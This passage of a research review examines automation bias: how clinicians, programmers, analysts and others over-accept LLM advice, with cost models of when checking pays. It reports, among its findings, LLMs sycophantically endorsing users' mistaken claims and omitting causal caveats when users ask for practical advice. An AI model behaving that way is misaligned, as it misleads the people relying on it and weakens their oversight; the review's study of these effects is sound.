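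Clinicians cannot reliably judge from their own confidence which of these situations they are in. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes an experiment by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked on difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. With the AI, they became more confident and found the work less demanding, even in cases where they had changed a right answer to a wrong one. Their confidence rose without justification in about a third of cases. Rosbach's participants also became more confident with AI, and the more confident ones relied on it more.

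### Novices and experts

The clearest evidence that novices have more to gain comes from *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The participants were 28 physicians from a hospital in Chengdu, seven at each of four levels of seniority, from doctors who had just finished residency to consultants in blood diseases. Each physician diagnosed five cases of rare blood disease, first alone, then after seeing ten possible diagnoses from an OpenAI model, and finally after reading the model's reasoning.

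The less experienced physicians became significantly more accurate, while the specialists did not. When the LLM's output lacked the right diagnosis, physicians often failed to improve and sometimes got worse. Only the drops in accuracy are evidence of harm, since a list without the right answer is unlikely to help. The study had no group that reconsidered each case without the LLM, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the case again.

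Novices can gain more than experts from an LLM's advice even when both judge it equally well. Suppose an LLM is right in 70% of cases and two doctors respond to it in the same way. Each adopts the LLM's answer 80% of the time when only the LLM is right, and abandons their own answer half the time when only they are right. If their errors are independent of the LLM's, their results over 100 cases would be as follows.

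| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Right before seeing the advice | 30 | 70 |
| Mistakes corrected | 39 | 17 |
| Right answers lost | 4–5 | 10–11 |
| Right after seeing the advice | about 65 | about 76 |

The novice gains about 35 cases and the expert only six. The expert also loses more than twice as many right answers as the novice, but only because the expert had more to begin with. So a trial does not show that novices use the advice wisely just because they benefit most, or that experts are more gullible just because they lose more right answers.

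LLMs and physicians tend to make errors on the same cases. Yu and colleagues found that LLMs did better on the cases that the admitting physicians had diagnosed more accurately, with a correlation of 0.57 for whether the right answer appeared in the top ten. An LLM that fails on the same hard cases as its user provides less help than its overall accuracy suggests, and the user is less able to notice the failure.

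The mammography figures need similar care. Very experienced radiologists correctly read 45.5% of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions, compared with 19.8% for the inexperienced, but they would probably have outscored the inexperienced on those mammograms without any advice too. If the very experienced would have scored 75% alone and the inexperienced 50%, wrong suggestions would have lowered both groups' scores by about 30 points. The separate measure of how far readers leaned towards suggestions that were too high is more convincing, and it shows that experienced readers leaned less. The readers' own ratings also suggest that experience helps, as the inexperienced group gave the supposed AI a median of nine out of ten for accuracy and their own skills two out of ten.

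Rosbach and colleagues also found that people with more experience gave less weight to the AI. Using their model, they estimate a difference of about 0.17 between the most and least experienced groups, on a scale from 0 to 1. Only two participants had less than five years' experience, so the estimate depends mostly on comparisons among experienced participants. Relying less on an AI helps only when the AI is wrong, and they point out that experienced pathologists may ignore good advice. They cite a 2005 study by Dreiseitl and Binder in which less experienced physicians were more likely to change a diagnosis when a system disagreed with them.

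The studies disagree on whether experts benefit less from LLMs. The general cardiologists benefited, but the blood specialists did not. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (2026) compared 42 intermediate and senior orthopaedic physicians and found no significant difference in how much the two groups gained (p = 0.10). According to the paper, the sample was too small to treat this as evidence of equal benefit.

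On balance, clinical experience seems to reduce deference to wrong advice without eliminating it, but that evidence mostly concerns commission errors. The screening readers who missed cancers after the AI missed them were working professionals, and in aviation, experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones.

Experts may also lose skill once they have an aid. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. In colonoscopies performed without the AI, doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% during the three months before its introduction and 22.4% during the three months after. The doctors may have come to depend on the AI's prompts, but a change in the mix of patients or in the season could also have lowered the rate. Comparing these centres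 over the same six months with others that had not introduced the AI would help separate those explanations.

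## Experiments and surveys on reliance on language models in programming, security and other work

Experiments on LLM-written postconditions are closer to specification work than the clinical trials are. A postcondition is a line of code stating what must be true when a function finishes. For a pump, one might state that after each bolus the hourly total equals the old total plus the new dose. Programmers reviewing a postcondition, like people reviewing a specification, judge a rule that has to hold in every case, whereas a doctor judges a diagnosis for one patient.

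### Small specifications written by a language model

Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professionals. Each programmer saw ten functions, each paired with a postcondition written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. They had to assume each function was right and decide whether its postcondition described it correctly. They recognised 73.9% of the correct postconditions but only 49.0% of the wrong ones, and were about equally confident in both cases.

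The gap was largest for a function that returns the items two lists have in common, without repeats. The wrong postcondition did not remove repeats, so it would reject a correct result whenever a shared item appeared twice in the first list. Only 10% of the programmers who saw it noticed the error, while 92% of those who saw the correct version approved it.

In signal-detection terms, the overall rates give a d′ of about 0.6, the same as for the undergraduates who reviewed LLM-drafted domain models. The programmers were less biased towards acceptance, with a criterion of about −0.33 instead of −0.74, and they had less reason to be, since half the postconditions were wrong. Their main problem was that they had trouble telling correct postconditions from wrong ones. Removing the bias altogether would have raised the share of wrong postconditions they caught only from 49% to about 62%, and they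 would have rejected more correct ones.

Kaufman and colleagues suggest that programmers may be biased towards accepting AI output, or that finding a fault may be harder than confirming that a statement is correct. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because it included no human-written postconditions. Some evidence favours the second explanation. When ten programmers reasoned aloud in a follow-up, they tried to construct a failing example mostly after they suspected a fault. People judging the capture-the-flag specifications, with no AI involved, also seemed to stop looking once they had found a case that worked.

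Programmers who wrongly accepted a faulty postcondition took 97 seconds on average, while those who caught the fault took 123. The extra time may have helped them find the fault, or they may have spent it confirming a problem they had already noticed. Neither programming experience nor experience writing assertions predicted accuracy.

Many tools now add an English explanation to help the reviewer. In this experiment, explanations did not improve accuracy overall, even when they matched the postcondition exactly. When an explanation omitted one of the postcondition's conditions, programmers were less accurate than with an exact explanation and more confident than with none. An engineer who reads "the pump limits each bolus" beside a longer formula may feel they understand the formula without having checked the rest of it.

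*Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025) describes an experiment in which programmers repaired code using a program prover, software that checks mathematically whether code meets its specification. Programmers without an LLM did as well as or better than those with one on most measures. Complete novices could benefit from the LLM on simple bugs, but novices risked failure through what the paper calls a "hallucination loop". Experts could often recognise and ignore the bad answers. The LLM was GPT-4o mini, a small model that is now dated. The prover could reject a wrong repair but, like a model checker, could not check whether the specification was right.

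An LLM can also act as the reviewer. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) summarises a controlled study in which expert developers received LLM-written code reviews. The reviews redirected the developers' attention and led them to find more minor problems, but no additional serious ones, and saved them no time. This suggests that an engineer could work through a long list of comments on a pump specification without finding the missing bolus limit. The result is not evidence of omission errors, which would require developers to find fewer serious problems with the reviews than without them.

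### The effort of correcting a suggestion

People who reject a requirement often have to write a better one. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested whether this kind of extra work discourages people from reporting errors. They asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse-gas figures from company reports. Each screen showed a table and a figure that was correct "according to the AI", although the researchers had prepared the figures by hand. All the workers marked figures as right or wrong, and half also had to enter the right value whenever they marked one as wrong.

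Workers who had to supply the right value let more errors through, a result that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites as evidence of automation bias. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was no worse (68%, compared with 66% for the others). The extra work made them less willing to reject figures, whether right or wrong. That could still be dangerous in a pump specification, where accepting a wrong dose limit does more harm than querying a correct one.

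The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also mentions that people with more favourable attitudes to AI corrected fewer errors. Beck and colleagues had measured these attitudes in a survey a week earlier, and found that sceptical workers were more accurate. However, four of the seven figures the researchers scored were wrong, which favoured the sceptics. Sceptics also rejected more correct figures, and might have done worse than the enthusiasts with a draft that was 95% correct.

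The kind of error affected how often workers caught it much more than the extra work did. Workers caught 82% of misspelt numbers and about 77% of numbers taken from the wrong cell of the table, but 31% of errors that they could recognise only by applying the accounting rules, which were at the bottom of every screen. Neither a bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers nor seeing three wrong figures at the start made a difference. No group worked without suggestions, so some workers who missed the rule-based errors might have made the same mistakes alone.

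These participants were paid and unfamiliar with the subject, and professionals may behave differently. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that did not find it used experts on tasks suited to their work. The survey suggests that participants in the other nine had little incentive to review the AI's recommendations properly. But experts also know more, so this pattern does not show whether motivation or knowledge protected them.

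### Confident answers that are wrong

The workers in the emissions experiment saw only figures, but an LLM can also argue for its answer. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether people learn to distrust an LLM that keeps arguing for wrong answers. Participants answered 30 reasoning questions, each with two options, then discussed five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each and could change their answers. The researchers instructed some LLMs to always argue for the right answer and others for the wrong one.

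When participants learned the correct answer after each discussion, the accurate LLM persuaded them 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and Jones and colleagues found no reliable difference. Participants evidently could not tell from the arguments alone which LLM was misleading them.

Reviewers of specifications usually work without such feedback, since a wrong requirement may not cause trouble until testing or use. But the experiment was a severe test, because ordinary LLMs are not designed to mislead people on every question, and the questions were so tricky that students in an earlier trial got only 47% right, no better than guessing. An engineer who knows infusion pumps could detect some bad advice even without being given the answer.

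In the fourth experiment, participants followed LLM advisers 83% of the time and human ones 65%. The LLMs may have argued better, since the human and LLM advisers wrote their own arguments, so the gap does not necessarily show deference to machines. When physicians in an earlier experiment received identical wrong advice labelled as coming from a human or a machine, it misled them by similar amounts. Jones and colleagues also found that conversation with an LLM was substantially more persuasive than a one-line hint giving its answer, and cockpit aids could not argue with their users in this way.

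An analyst who does not know a drug's maximum hourly dose should mark it as unresolved, even if an LLM offers a plausible number. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied the choice between answering a question and leaving it open, in five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that their LLM almost always got wrong.

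In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 3%. In another, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100. AI advice reduced how often people declined to answer just as much when it appeared automatically as when they could choose to ask for it.

Some participants gained ten cents for a right answer and lost ten for a wrong one. In the experiment that measured confidence, these incentives raised accuracy with AI from 10% to 17%, and people asked for advice slightly less often. They still declined to answer only 2% of the questions, although declining cost nothing. On those figures, they lost about six cents per question on average.

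Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the advice was usually wrong, sensible delegation to a reliable tool cannot explain the results. That does not quite follow, because participants did not know how unreliable the advice was. Several stronger LLMs often answered all but the hardest of these questions correctly, so someone used to a good LLM had some reason to believe the answer. The results show how harmful that belief can be when it is mistaken, but not that participants were careless to hold it.

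They cite experiments by Shaw and Nave (2026) in which people who consulted an AI that the researchers had secretly set to give wrong answers were similarly less accurate and more confident. Neither payment for accuracy nor time pressure eliminated the effect.

### Seeing a tool fail

People who learn how often a tool fails might still not change their behaviour much. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, using a tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. Each of 577 American adults watched it attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five. They then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, earning $0.50 each time it succeeded. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding exactly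 what the chance is worth to them.

| Errors seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Value if the tool kept succeeding at the same rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

Bids fell by six cents, while the value in the last column fell by 20 cents. Participants therefore reacted only weakly to the errors, but they did not overpay for the tool. If anything, those who had seen only one error bid less than it was worth. However, they had to write their own instructions and may have doubted that the tool would succeed as often for them as it had in the demonstration.

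Anthis and colleagues expected errors on easy diagrams to put people off more than errors on hard ones, since a tool that fails on simple work seems less predictable. The average bids were $0.23 for easy diagrams and $0.25 for hard ones, and the difference was not significant. In an exploratory analysis, the difference was larger among people who rarely read or watched anything about AI and had seen five errors.

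The bids measure willingness to use the tool, not failure to check its output. Someone could pay for an unreliable tool and inspect every diagram, or bid low and then accept whatever it produced. In specification work, the employer often decides whether to use an LLM, and the analyst decides only how carefully to review the draft.

### Security experts and novices

Software reverse engineering resembles specification work done backwards, because the analyst starts with a finished program, without its source code, and has to write down what it does. Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026), in *Decompiling the Synergy*, compared 24 experts and 24 novices on two such programs of similar difficulty. Each person had an LLM for one program, chosen at random, but not for the other. The LLM could summarise functions, suggest names, look for security flaws and answer questions.

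Two researchers scored each written explanation out of eight, and the team divided the score by the minutes spent. With the LLM, novices' average rose from about 0.04 to 0.07 points a minute, a gain of 98%. Experts did not improve significantly. Novices' rates with the LLM were not significantly different from experts', but this does not show that they were equal, especially with only 24 people in each group. Because the score is divided by time, novices could also raise their rate by finishing sooner without understanding more.

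With the LLM, experts spent much less time on several well-known algorithms and more on some of the program's custom code. They may have put the saved time into the harder parts, but they did not understand the whole program significantly faster.

Twenty of the 96 explanations contained at least one misunderstanding, ten from people with the LLM and ten from people without it. The LLM did not make such errors more common overall, but it seems to have introduced a new kind. Three participants described a security flaw that did not exist, and in each case the LLM had suggested it. EURECOM, one of the institutions behind the study, reported in a summary that the LLM misled people in about 20% of sessions. That figure appears to include all the misunderstandings, although half came from people who did not have the LLM.

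People who named and annotated more parts of the program themselves understood it better, but names and notes that the LLM inserted directly were not linked to better understanding. Similarly, students who redrew an LLM's diagrams scored higher. In both cases, better understanding may have led to the extra work, since people who already understand a program can name more of its parts. The most successful participants also tended to consult the LLM when they first opened a function instead of asking it for help repeatedly. This timing may not have caused their success, because they may have needed less help.

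Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025), in *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, compared security decisions made with and without an LLM. Their evidence is much weaker because they held two focus groups of master's students, 11 without an LLM and 10 who could use one, and did not assign people at random. The LLM group did better on most routine tasks. For example, 88% correctly identified an email as harmless, compared with 18% of the other group. The LLM group's answers to one hard question about defence strategies were inconsistent and often wrong.

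Pekaric and colleagues attribute some of the failures to over-reliance, but they did not record the LLMs' output for each question, so they cannot show that anyone followed bad advice. The clearest sign that the LLMs influenced people is how closely the LLM group agreed. When matching defences to threats, everyone in that group paired spare backup systems with ransomware and decoy systems with long-running targeted attacks, while about 55% of the other group made each pairing. Both pairings are sensible, so the agreement did no harm, but the whole group might have chosen a bad pairing if the LLMs had produced one.

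### What people say about their own checking

Surveys cover many more working situations than experiments can. In *Model-Assisted and Human-Guided* (2025), a survey of software professionals, 83% said they used LLM-generated code as a reference and modified it, and 36% said they copied and pasted it directly, often for simple or repetitive tasks. These answers overlap because the same person may do both. About a quarter (34 people) said they would be comfortable putting LLM-written code into a live system without human review.

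In *Students' Perceptions of the Use of LLMs in Requirements Engineering Education*, Guardado, Parveen and colleagues (2025) surveyed 179 students at two Finnish universities, Tampere and Oulu. More than 70% said that LLMs had improved their understanding of requirements engineering, and more than 70% were concerned about future over-reliance. Roughly half were neutral about trusting LLM output, and over a quarter expressed some distrust.

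In their coursework, the students usually had to attempt a task before using an LLM and then compare the results, so their answers are weak evidence of what they would do with a ready-made draft. One student who had followed this order wrote of ChatGPT, "I would have preferred starting with it." Both courses gave bonus points for completing the survey, and the instructors helped write it, which may have encouraged favourable answers about the course.

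More basically, people cannot report errors they did not notice. An analyst who reads every line of a draft but fails to notice that the bolus limit is missing can truthfully say that they checked it. The programmers who judged postconditions were as confident when wrong as when right, so asking them how well they had done would not have identified the poor reviewers. The reverse-engineering study by Basque and colleagues allows a more direct comparison between opinion and performance. Experts rated several of the LLM's features as useful, yet their measured performance hardly changed.

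Behavioural records avoid some of these problems. According to *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026), Sabouri and colleagues observed that developers readily accepted AI suggestions at first but eventually kept only 52% of them. The paper cites this as support for its concern about automation bias. The finding could equally show that developers check code after inserting it, since a programmer can accept a suggestion in order to run it. Distinguishing the two would require knowing whether the discarded suggestions were worse than the ones developers kept.

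Usage counts are just as ambiguous. In the reverse-engineering study, people who often used LLMs for such work made about 20 requests per program, compared with 35 for less experienced users, but understood the programs no better. They may have made fewer requests because they thought more independently, or because they trusted the first answer more.

Time records can show that checking takes a lot of time. EURECOM cites a trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, in which experienced developers were 19% slower when they could use AI tools from early 2025. Much of the extra time went on checking, correcting or undoing the tools' output. The result may differ for newer tools, or for developers who know their projects less well than these did. A team that adopts an LLM to meet a deadline has a reason to cut this work short, and its members could still say in a survey that they review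 everything.

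## Which aviation and clinical findings carry over to language models

Experiments in cockpits and clinics help predict how engineers will review LLM-written specifications only where the same causes of automation bias are present. Five causes recur in those experiments.

| Cause | Present when an LLM drafts a specification? | Result that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Divided attention | Sometimes; reviewers can often set other work aside | People missed an automated routine's failures when they also had manual tasks, but not when monitoring was their only task |
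| Verification cost | Yes, and often higher than in a cockpit | Workers checking emissions figures caught 82% of misspelt numbers but only 31% of errors that required the accounting rules |
| The aid's track record | Yes, but success on one task may say little about the next | People monitored an aid less well when its reliability stayed constant |
| Time pressure | Often, from project deadlines | A ten-second countdown raised pathologists' average reliance on AI only from 0.48 to 0.54 |
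| Anchoring on a first answer | Yes; the LLM's answer comes first in AI-first work and the analyst's own in human-first work | Pathologists gave the AI's estimate a weight of about 0.44, while people who ranked requirements before seeing an LLM's ranking mostly kept their own |

The finding about the effort of verification seems the safest to apply to language models. The emissions workers at least had the accounting rules on every screen, whereas someone reviewing a pump specification may first have to find out what the rules are.

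*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* emphasises divided attention, but this is a weaker basis for prediction. Divided attention could affect an engineer who reviews drafts between meetings. If an engineer with a free afternoon approves the same bad requirements, the cause is something else, and a lighter workload will not help much.

### A long draft of uneven quality

A draft specification can contain a hundred claims, most of them right, whereas an alert contains only one. Suppose an engineer has an hour to review 60 requirements. A minute is enough to see that Flow Rate is an attribute, but working out what a temporal formula permits might take ten. The engineer could then examine only six formulas properly and would have to guess which ones to choose. People would therefore probably accept a larger share of the errors in a longer draft, although one absurd requirement might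 also make them suspicious of the rest.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied people checking AI agents, which use an LLM to carry out tasks in many steps. Participants missed small but consequential errors in a long display of the agent's steps. A new display that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully affect their accuracy. These results fit the prediction about length but do not test it. A test would need to show the same claims to some reviewers one at a time and to others as a single document.

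An LLM's reliability also varies more than that of most cockpit aids. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call leading systems' abilities "jagged" because the systems do well on some difficult tasks and fail on simpler ones. Wording matters too, and Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, cite studies in which LLMs' judgements changed with the order of the options.

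Varying reliability kept people alert in the monitoring experiment, where anyone watching for a malfunction could see it. It may not do the same for reviewers of LLM-written specifications. A specification reads equally smoothly where the LLM had good information and where it had none, so the reviewer has to guess which parts are weak.

People seem to be bad at predicting which problems a language model will get right. In laboratory experiments reported in *Human Learning about AI* (2024), participants predicting ChatGPT's performance on maths problems relied heavily on how hard the problems are for people, which was unrelated to ChatGPT's success. An engineer who thinks this way would check the LLM's timing formulas closely but skim its conversion of micrograms to milligrams, where a slip could cause a thousandfold overdose.

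An experiment on management consultants comes closest to testing the effect of uneven reliability on acceptance. The researchers chose a task that looked like ordinary consulting work but that the LLM handled badly (Lijo, 2026, *Counting the Bandages*). Consultants with the LLM finished faster than those without it but were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. They may have trusted it too much, but as Lijo points out, they may also have checked little because not much depended on the answer.

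### Checking without instruments or feedback

The pilots who shut down a healthy engine could check five other fire indicators. An analyst has the user stories, and perhaps a standard or a colleague, but no instrument that shows how many boluses an hour are safe. Without such a check, analysts should be more likely to accept wrong output, though the increase may be smaller than expected, since the pilots gained so little from their indicators. The difference matters more for the remedy, because a pilot can correct the mistake by looking at the panel, while an analyst who only rereads the draft gets no new evidence. Mammography is a better guide than aviation here, because the radiologist and the AI interpret the same image.

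Engineers can supply some of the missing checks themselves, such as a hazard list, or a model checker for rules that somebody has already written. For recommendations that have no agreed right answer, Vardi and Sedoc propose asking the LLM again, reordering the options, and then making the context more specific or changing it to a related one. If the LLM recommends a different alarm threshold when the options are reordered, the analyst knows not to rely on the recommendation, though a consistent recommendation may still be wrong.

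Feedback also comes more slowly in specification work than in aviation. A flight crew can find out soon after landing whether the engine was on fire. A missing limit on boluses may come to light in testing or after years of hospital use, and the manufacturer may never trace the overdose to the specification. Over-acceptance should rise when nobody learns which drafts were wrong. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people learned to discount a misleading LLM only when they were told the right answers. The experiments tested the effect of feedback directly, but they covered five short discussions, while feedback on a specification can take years.

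Discovering an error can restore attention, at least for a while. A participant in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI systems, recalled an AI citing an article that did not exist. The participant said the discovery "snapped me out of it" and was a reminder to verify things. An invented dose limit may not be as easy to expose with a search as an invented article.

### An aid that explains and agrees

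The aid in Skitka's experiments displayed short messages, but an LLM can give a paragraph of reasons for every requirement. Readers may treat good prose as evidence of good content. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites studies in which users took ChatGPT's fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, adds that an LLM keeps the same voice in every field. A software engineer discussing pharmacology usually starts to sound unsure, which warns colleagues to check, but an LLM may give no such warning.

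According to the research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. If an LLM's explanation for making Flow Rate a class is "because every prescription has one", an analyst who knows the rule about attributes can see the mistake at once. If the explanation is meant to show that a list of hazards is complete, the analyst has to do the hazard analysis to check it. Explanations should therefore reduce over-reliance in the first case and may increase it in the second. The programmers who judged postconditions did no better overall with explanations, but nobody has run the same comparison on hazards.

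How cautiously an LLM answers also depends on what the user seems to want. Okumura gave four LLMs, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5, correlations from business data that did not justify any conclusion about causes. When the prompt asked for academic scrutiny, the LLMs withheld judgement in 92% to 100% of trials. When it asked for practical advice, they did so in only 7% to 18%. Asking them to reconsider the causal relationships restored their caution in at least 71% of cases. The LLMs could identify the problem but usually did not mention it when the user wanted a recommendation. The scenarios all concerned businesses adopting AI, so applying this finding to requirements work is a guess. If it does apply, an analyst who asks for "a requirement that prevents overdose" will get one without the caveats that a request for criticism would have produced.

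LLMs also tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* reports that sycophantic models endorse what users say more often than human judges do, and that users prefer and trust those models more. Suppose an analyst mistakenly writes, "The maximum dose already covers repeated boluses, doesn't it?" If the LLM says yes, it repeats the analyst's mistake, but its answer looks like a second opinion. No cockpit aid could do this, and the term "automation bias" describes it poorly because the error began with the person.

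Novices may be especially prone to automation bias. In *Who's the Leader?* (2025), a preliminary study of novices debugging machine-learning code, users who started from a wrong hypothesis asked ChatGPT poorly phrased questions and then followed irrelevant advice. Sycophancy should make users accept more wrong output, but studies of preference and trust do not measure how many more wrong requirements reviewers accept because of it.

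Finally, pilots have to fly with the aids in their cockpit, while an analyst can rewrite the prompt and ask for another draft. After several versions, the draft may feel like the analyst's own work, and people are often poor critics of their own work. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* described staying active in an exchange with an AI without necessarily thinking about what was being said.

The limited evidence does not show that people accept output more often when they request it. Requesting the advice made no difference in the film-detail experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, and MAGDA's users did not accept requested suggestions more often than automatic ones. Neither study tested ownership, which an experimenter could do by giving two groups the same draft and leading only one to believe that its own prompts had produced it.

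### Better models and rarer errors

A better LLM can reduce the number of errors in a finished specification even if the reviewer catches a smaller share of them. Suppose a draft has 100 elements, 20 of them wrong, and a reviewer accepts wrong elements at the undergraduates' rate of 67%. The finished specification would contain 13.4 errors on average. Now suppose a better LLM produces a draft with only two wrong elements, and the reviewer, used to good drafts, accepts wrong elements 95% of the time. The specification would then contain 1.9 errors on average, about a seventh as many.

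The improvement would disappear if the remaining errors were on average seven times as harmful. That could happen if better LLMs stop making obvious mistakes before less obvious ones. Producing more specifications could also cancel the improvement. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of an agency whose applications triple because of AI while better screening halves its error rate, so harmful approvals rise by 50%.

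The 95% in the example is an assumption, but Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* provides experimental evidence that people check a better aid less. 181 professional recruiters judged the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants, whose actual test scores the researcher knew. Some recruiters worked alone, and others received recommendations from an AI. The AI's quality varied at random, and the recruiters knew it in advance. Those with the better AI spent less time and effort and made less accurate judgements than those with the worse one. The effect came mainly from more experienced recruiters.

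This outcome is worse than the one in the example, where the better draft still led to the better specification. For the poor draft to lead to the better specification, its reviewer would have to catch at least 19 of its 20 errors. The undergraduates caught a far smaller share. An experienced engineer who distrusted the poor draft enough to start again from the sources might catch that many, and might also find the bolus hazard that neither draft mentioned.

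Rare targets are hard to catch even when no AI is involved. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and have found it in baggage screening and radiology. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analyse experiments in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not, knowing in advance what proportion were cancerous. When only 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, students missed 51.1% of those images on average. When cancerous cells were more common, students missed a smaller share but raised more false alarms.

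A majority vote made error detection slightly worse. If each reviewer has a 48.9% chance of catching an error, and the reviewers err independently, a majority of three catches it 48.4% of the time. Sending a requirement back whenever any of the three objects would catch 87% of errors on the same assumptions. Real reviewers would do less well because, as Epping and colleagues point out, people who all expect few positives tend to miss the same ones.

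It is partly sensible for reviewers to accept more when errors are rare. The undergraduates who reviewed domain models were weak at telling correct elements from wrong ones, with a d′ of about 0.6. A reviewer with that d′ who accepted 95% of wrong elements would accept about 99% of correct ones. If each draft had 98 correct elements and two wrong ones, this reviewer would delete about one correct element per draft and catch a wrong one only once in ten drafts.

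It is unclear how far the blood-cell results apply to specifications. The students judged hundreds of images by eye, whereas an engineer can reason about each requirement. The experiments closest to specification work do not resolve this uncertainty, because about half the requirements in the Florence experiment and half the postconditions shown to programmers were faulty.

### When deference becomes the right policy

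Checking a draft, like glancing at a gauge, pays only if the harm it is likely to prevent exceeds the effort. Lijo calculates the break-even error rate for checks that can miss an error, using three costs in minutes: κ, the average time to find an error that is there; R, the time to repair it; and c, the cost if it escapes. Checking pays as long as the error rate q is above a threshold:

q† = κ / (c − R)

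Above the threshold, the best checking time is κ ln(q/q†). If an error takes 5 minutes to find and 10 to repair, and missing it wastes 600 minutes, the threshold is about 0.85%.

Now suppose the error is a wrong bolus limit, and we treat the harm of missing it as equivalent to 600,000 minutes of checking. The threshold falls to about one in 120,000. The best check takes about 50 minutes if the LLM gets this requirement wrong 20% of the time, and about 39 minutes if it gets it wrong 2% of the time. A tenfold drop in the error rate therefore justifies shortening the check by about 11 minutes, but not skipping it.

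In coursework, by contrast, the rise from 67% to 95% of errors let through in the earlier example could be sensible. On this model, letting 67% through when 20% of elements are wrong is sensible if an escaped error takes up about 37 minutes more than a repaired one. When the error rate drops to 2%, the same reviewer should stop checking.

The model assumes that a reviewer who keeps looking will eventually find the error, so it does not cover an engineer who misreads temporal logic. More checking time would not help that engineer, but deferring to the LLM would be no safer.

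A team also has to know the error rate before it can safely stop checking. To be 95% confident that the rate is below the threshold q†, it needs about 3/q† audited drafts in a row without an error. Lijo gives 352 drafts for the 0.85% threshold. For the bolus limit, the team would need about 360,000, and a new version of the LLM could make the old audits irrelevant. Professional guidance for American lawyers is looser. According to *From Process to Evidence* (2026), Opinion 512 allows less verification when earlier testing gives a "reasonable basis" for relying on a tool's results. A safety team could meet a similar standard for glossary entries, but hardly for dose limits.

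Overestimating an LLM's accuracy can waste more time than underestimating it. With κ at 5 minutes, someone who believes an LLM is ten times more accurate than it is can finish each task about 12 minutes sooner but lose 33.5 minutes overall once the extra errors are counted. Someone who believes it is ten times less accurate loses about seven minutes. Lijo tested the effect of such beliefs on an AI reviewer rather than people. When told that the drafting model made a tenth of its actual errors, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, up from none. A team that uses a second LLM as a safeguard could have the same problem.

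Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* described their checking in similar cost-benefit terms. They said they checked more when the stakes were high and less when they were short of time, uninterested or confident in the AI. Some also recalled paying less attention without noticing it at the time, which a deliberate calculation can't explain.

Even a careful calculation can lead to a bad decision if it counts only the reviewer's own costs. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses between doing a task, delegating it to an AI, and delegating it with checks. In the paper's numerical example, the worker is right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Getting the task right instead of wrong is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution, which bears 0.3 of the worker's effort cost.

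Suppose a worker can't usefully check the AI's output, and doing the task takes one unit of effort. Delegating saves that unit but loses the worker 1.4 in expected success, so the worker does the task. If the AI improves to 70%, delegating loses the worker only 0.7, so the worker delegates. The institution then loses 1.3 in expected success and recovers 0.3 in effort, so the improvement leaves it one unit worse off. Once the AI is more accurate than the worker, both gain from delegation. The worker's choices involve no bias. In pump design, the largest loss falls on the patient, whose losses neither calculation includes unless a regulator or an employer adds them.

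According to research by Bastani and Cachon, described in Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, paying for vigilance gets harder as errors become rarer. Suppose an engineer needs $50 to make carefully reviewing a draft worth the effort, and the employer rewards only errors found. The reward per error then has to be at least $500 if one draft in ten contains an error, and at least $50,000 if one in a thousand does, even for an engineer who always finds the error.

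### One bias or several

Parasuraman and Manzey's account of complacency and automation bias as overlapping phenomena may extend to LLMs. The best argument for this is that pilots, radiologists and programmers have all approved wrong output that they had some means of checking. But their review attributes the effects to an interaction between the person, the situation and the automation, so it gives reason to expect some over-acceptance of LLM drafts but no basis for predicting the rate. Similar errors can also have different causes. The participants who approved losing capture-the-flag specifications, for example, had no machine to defer to.

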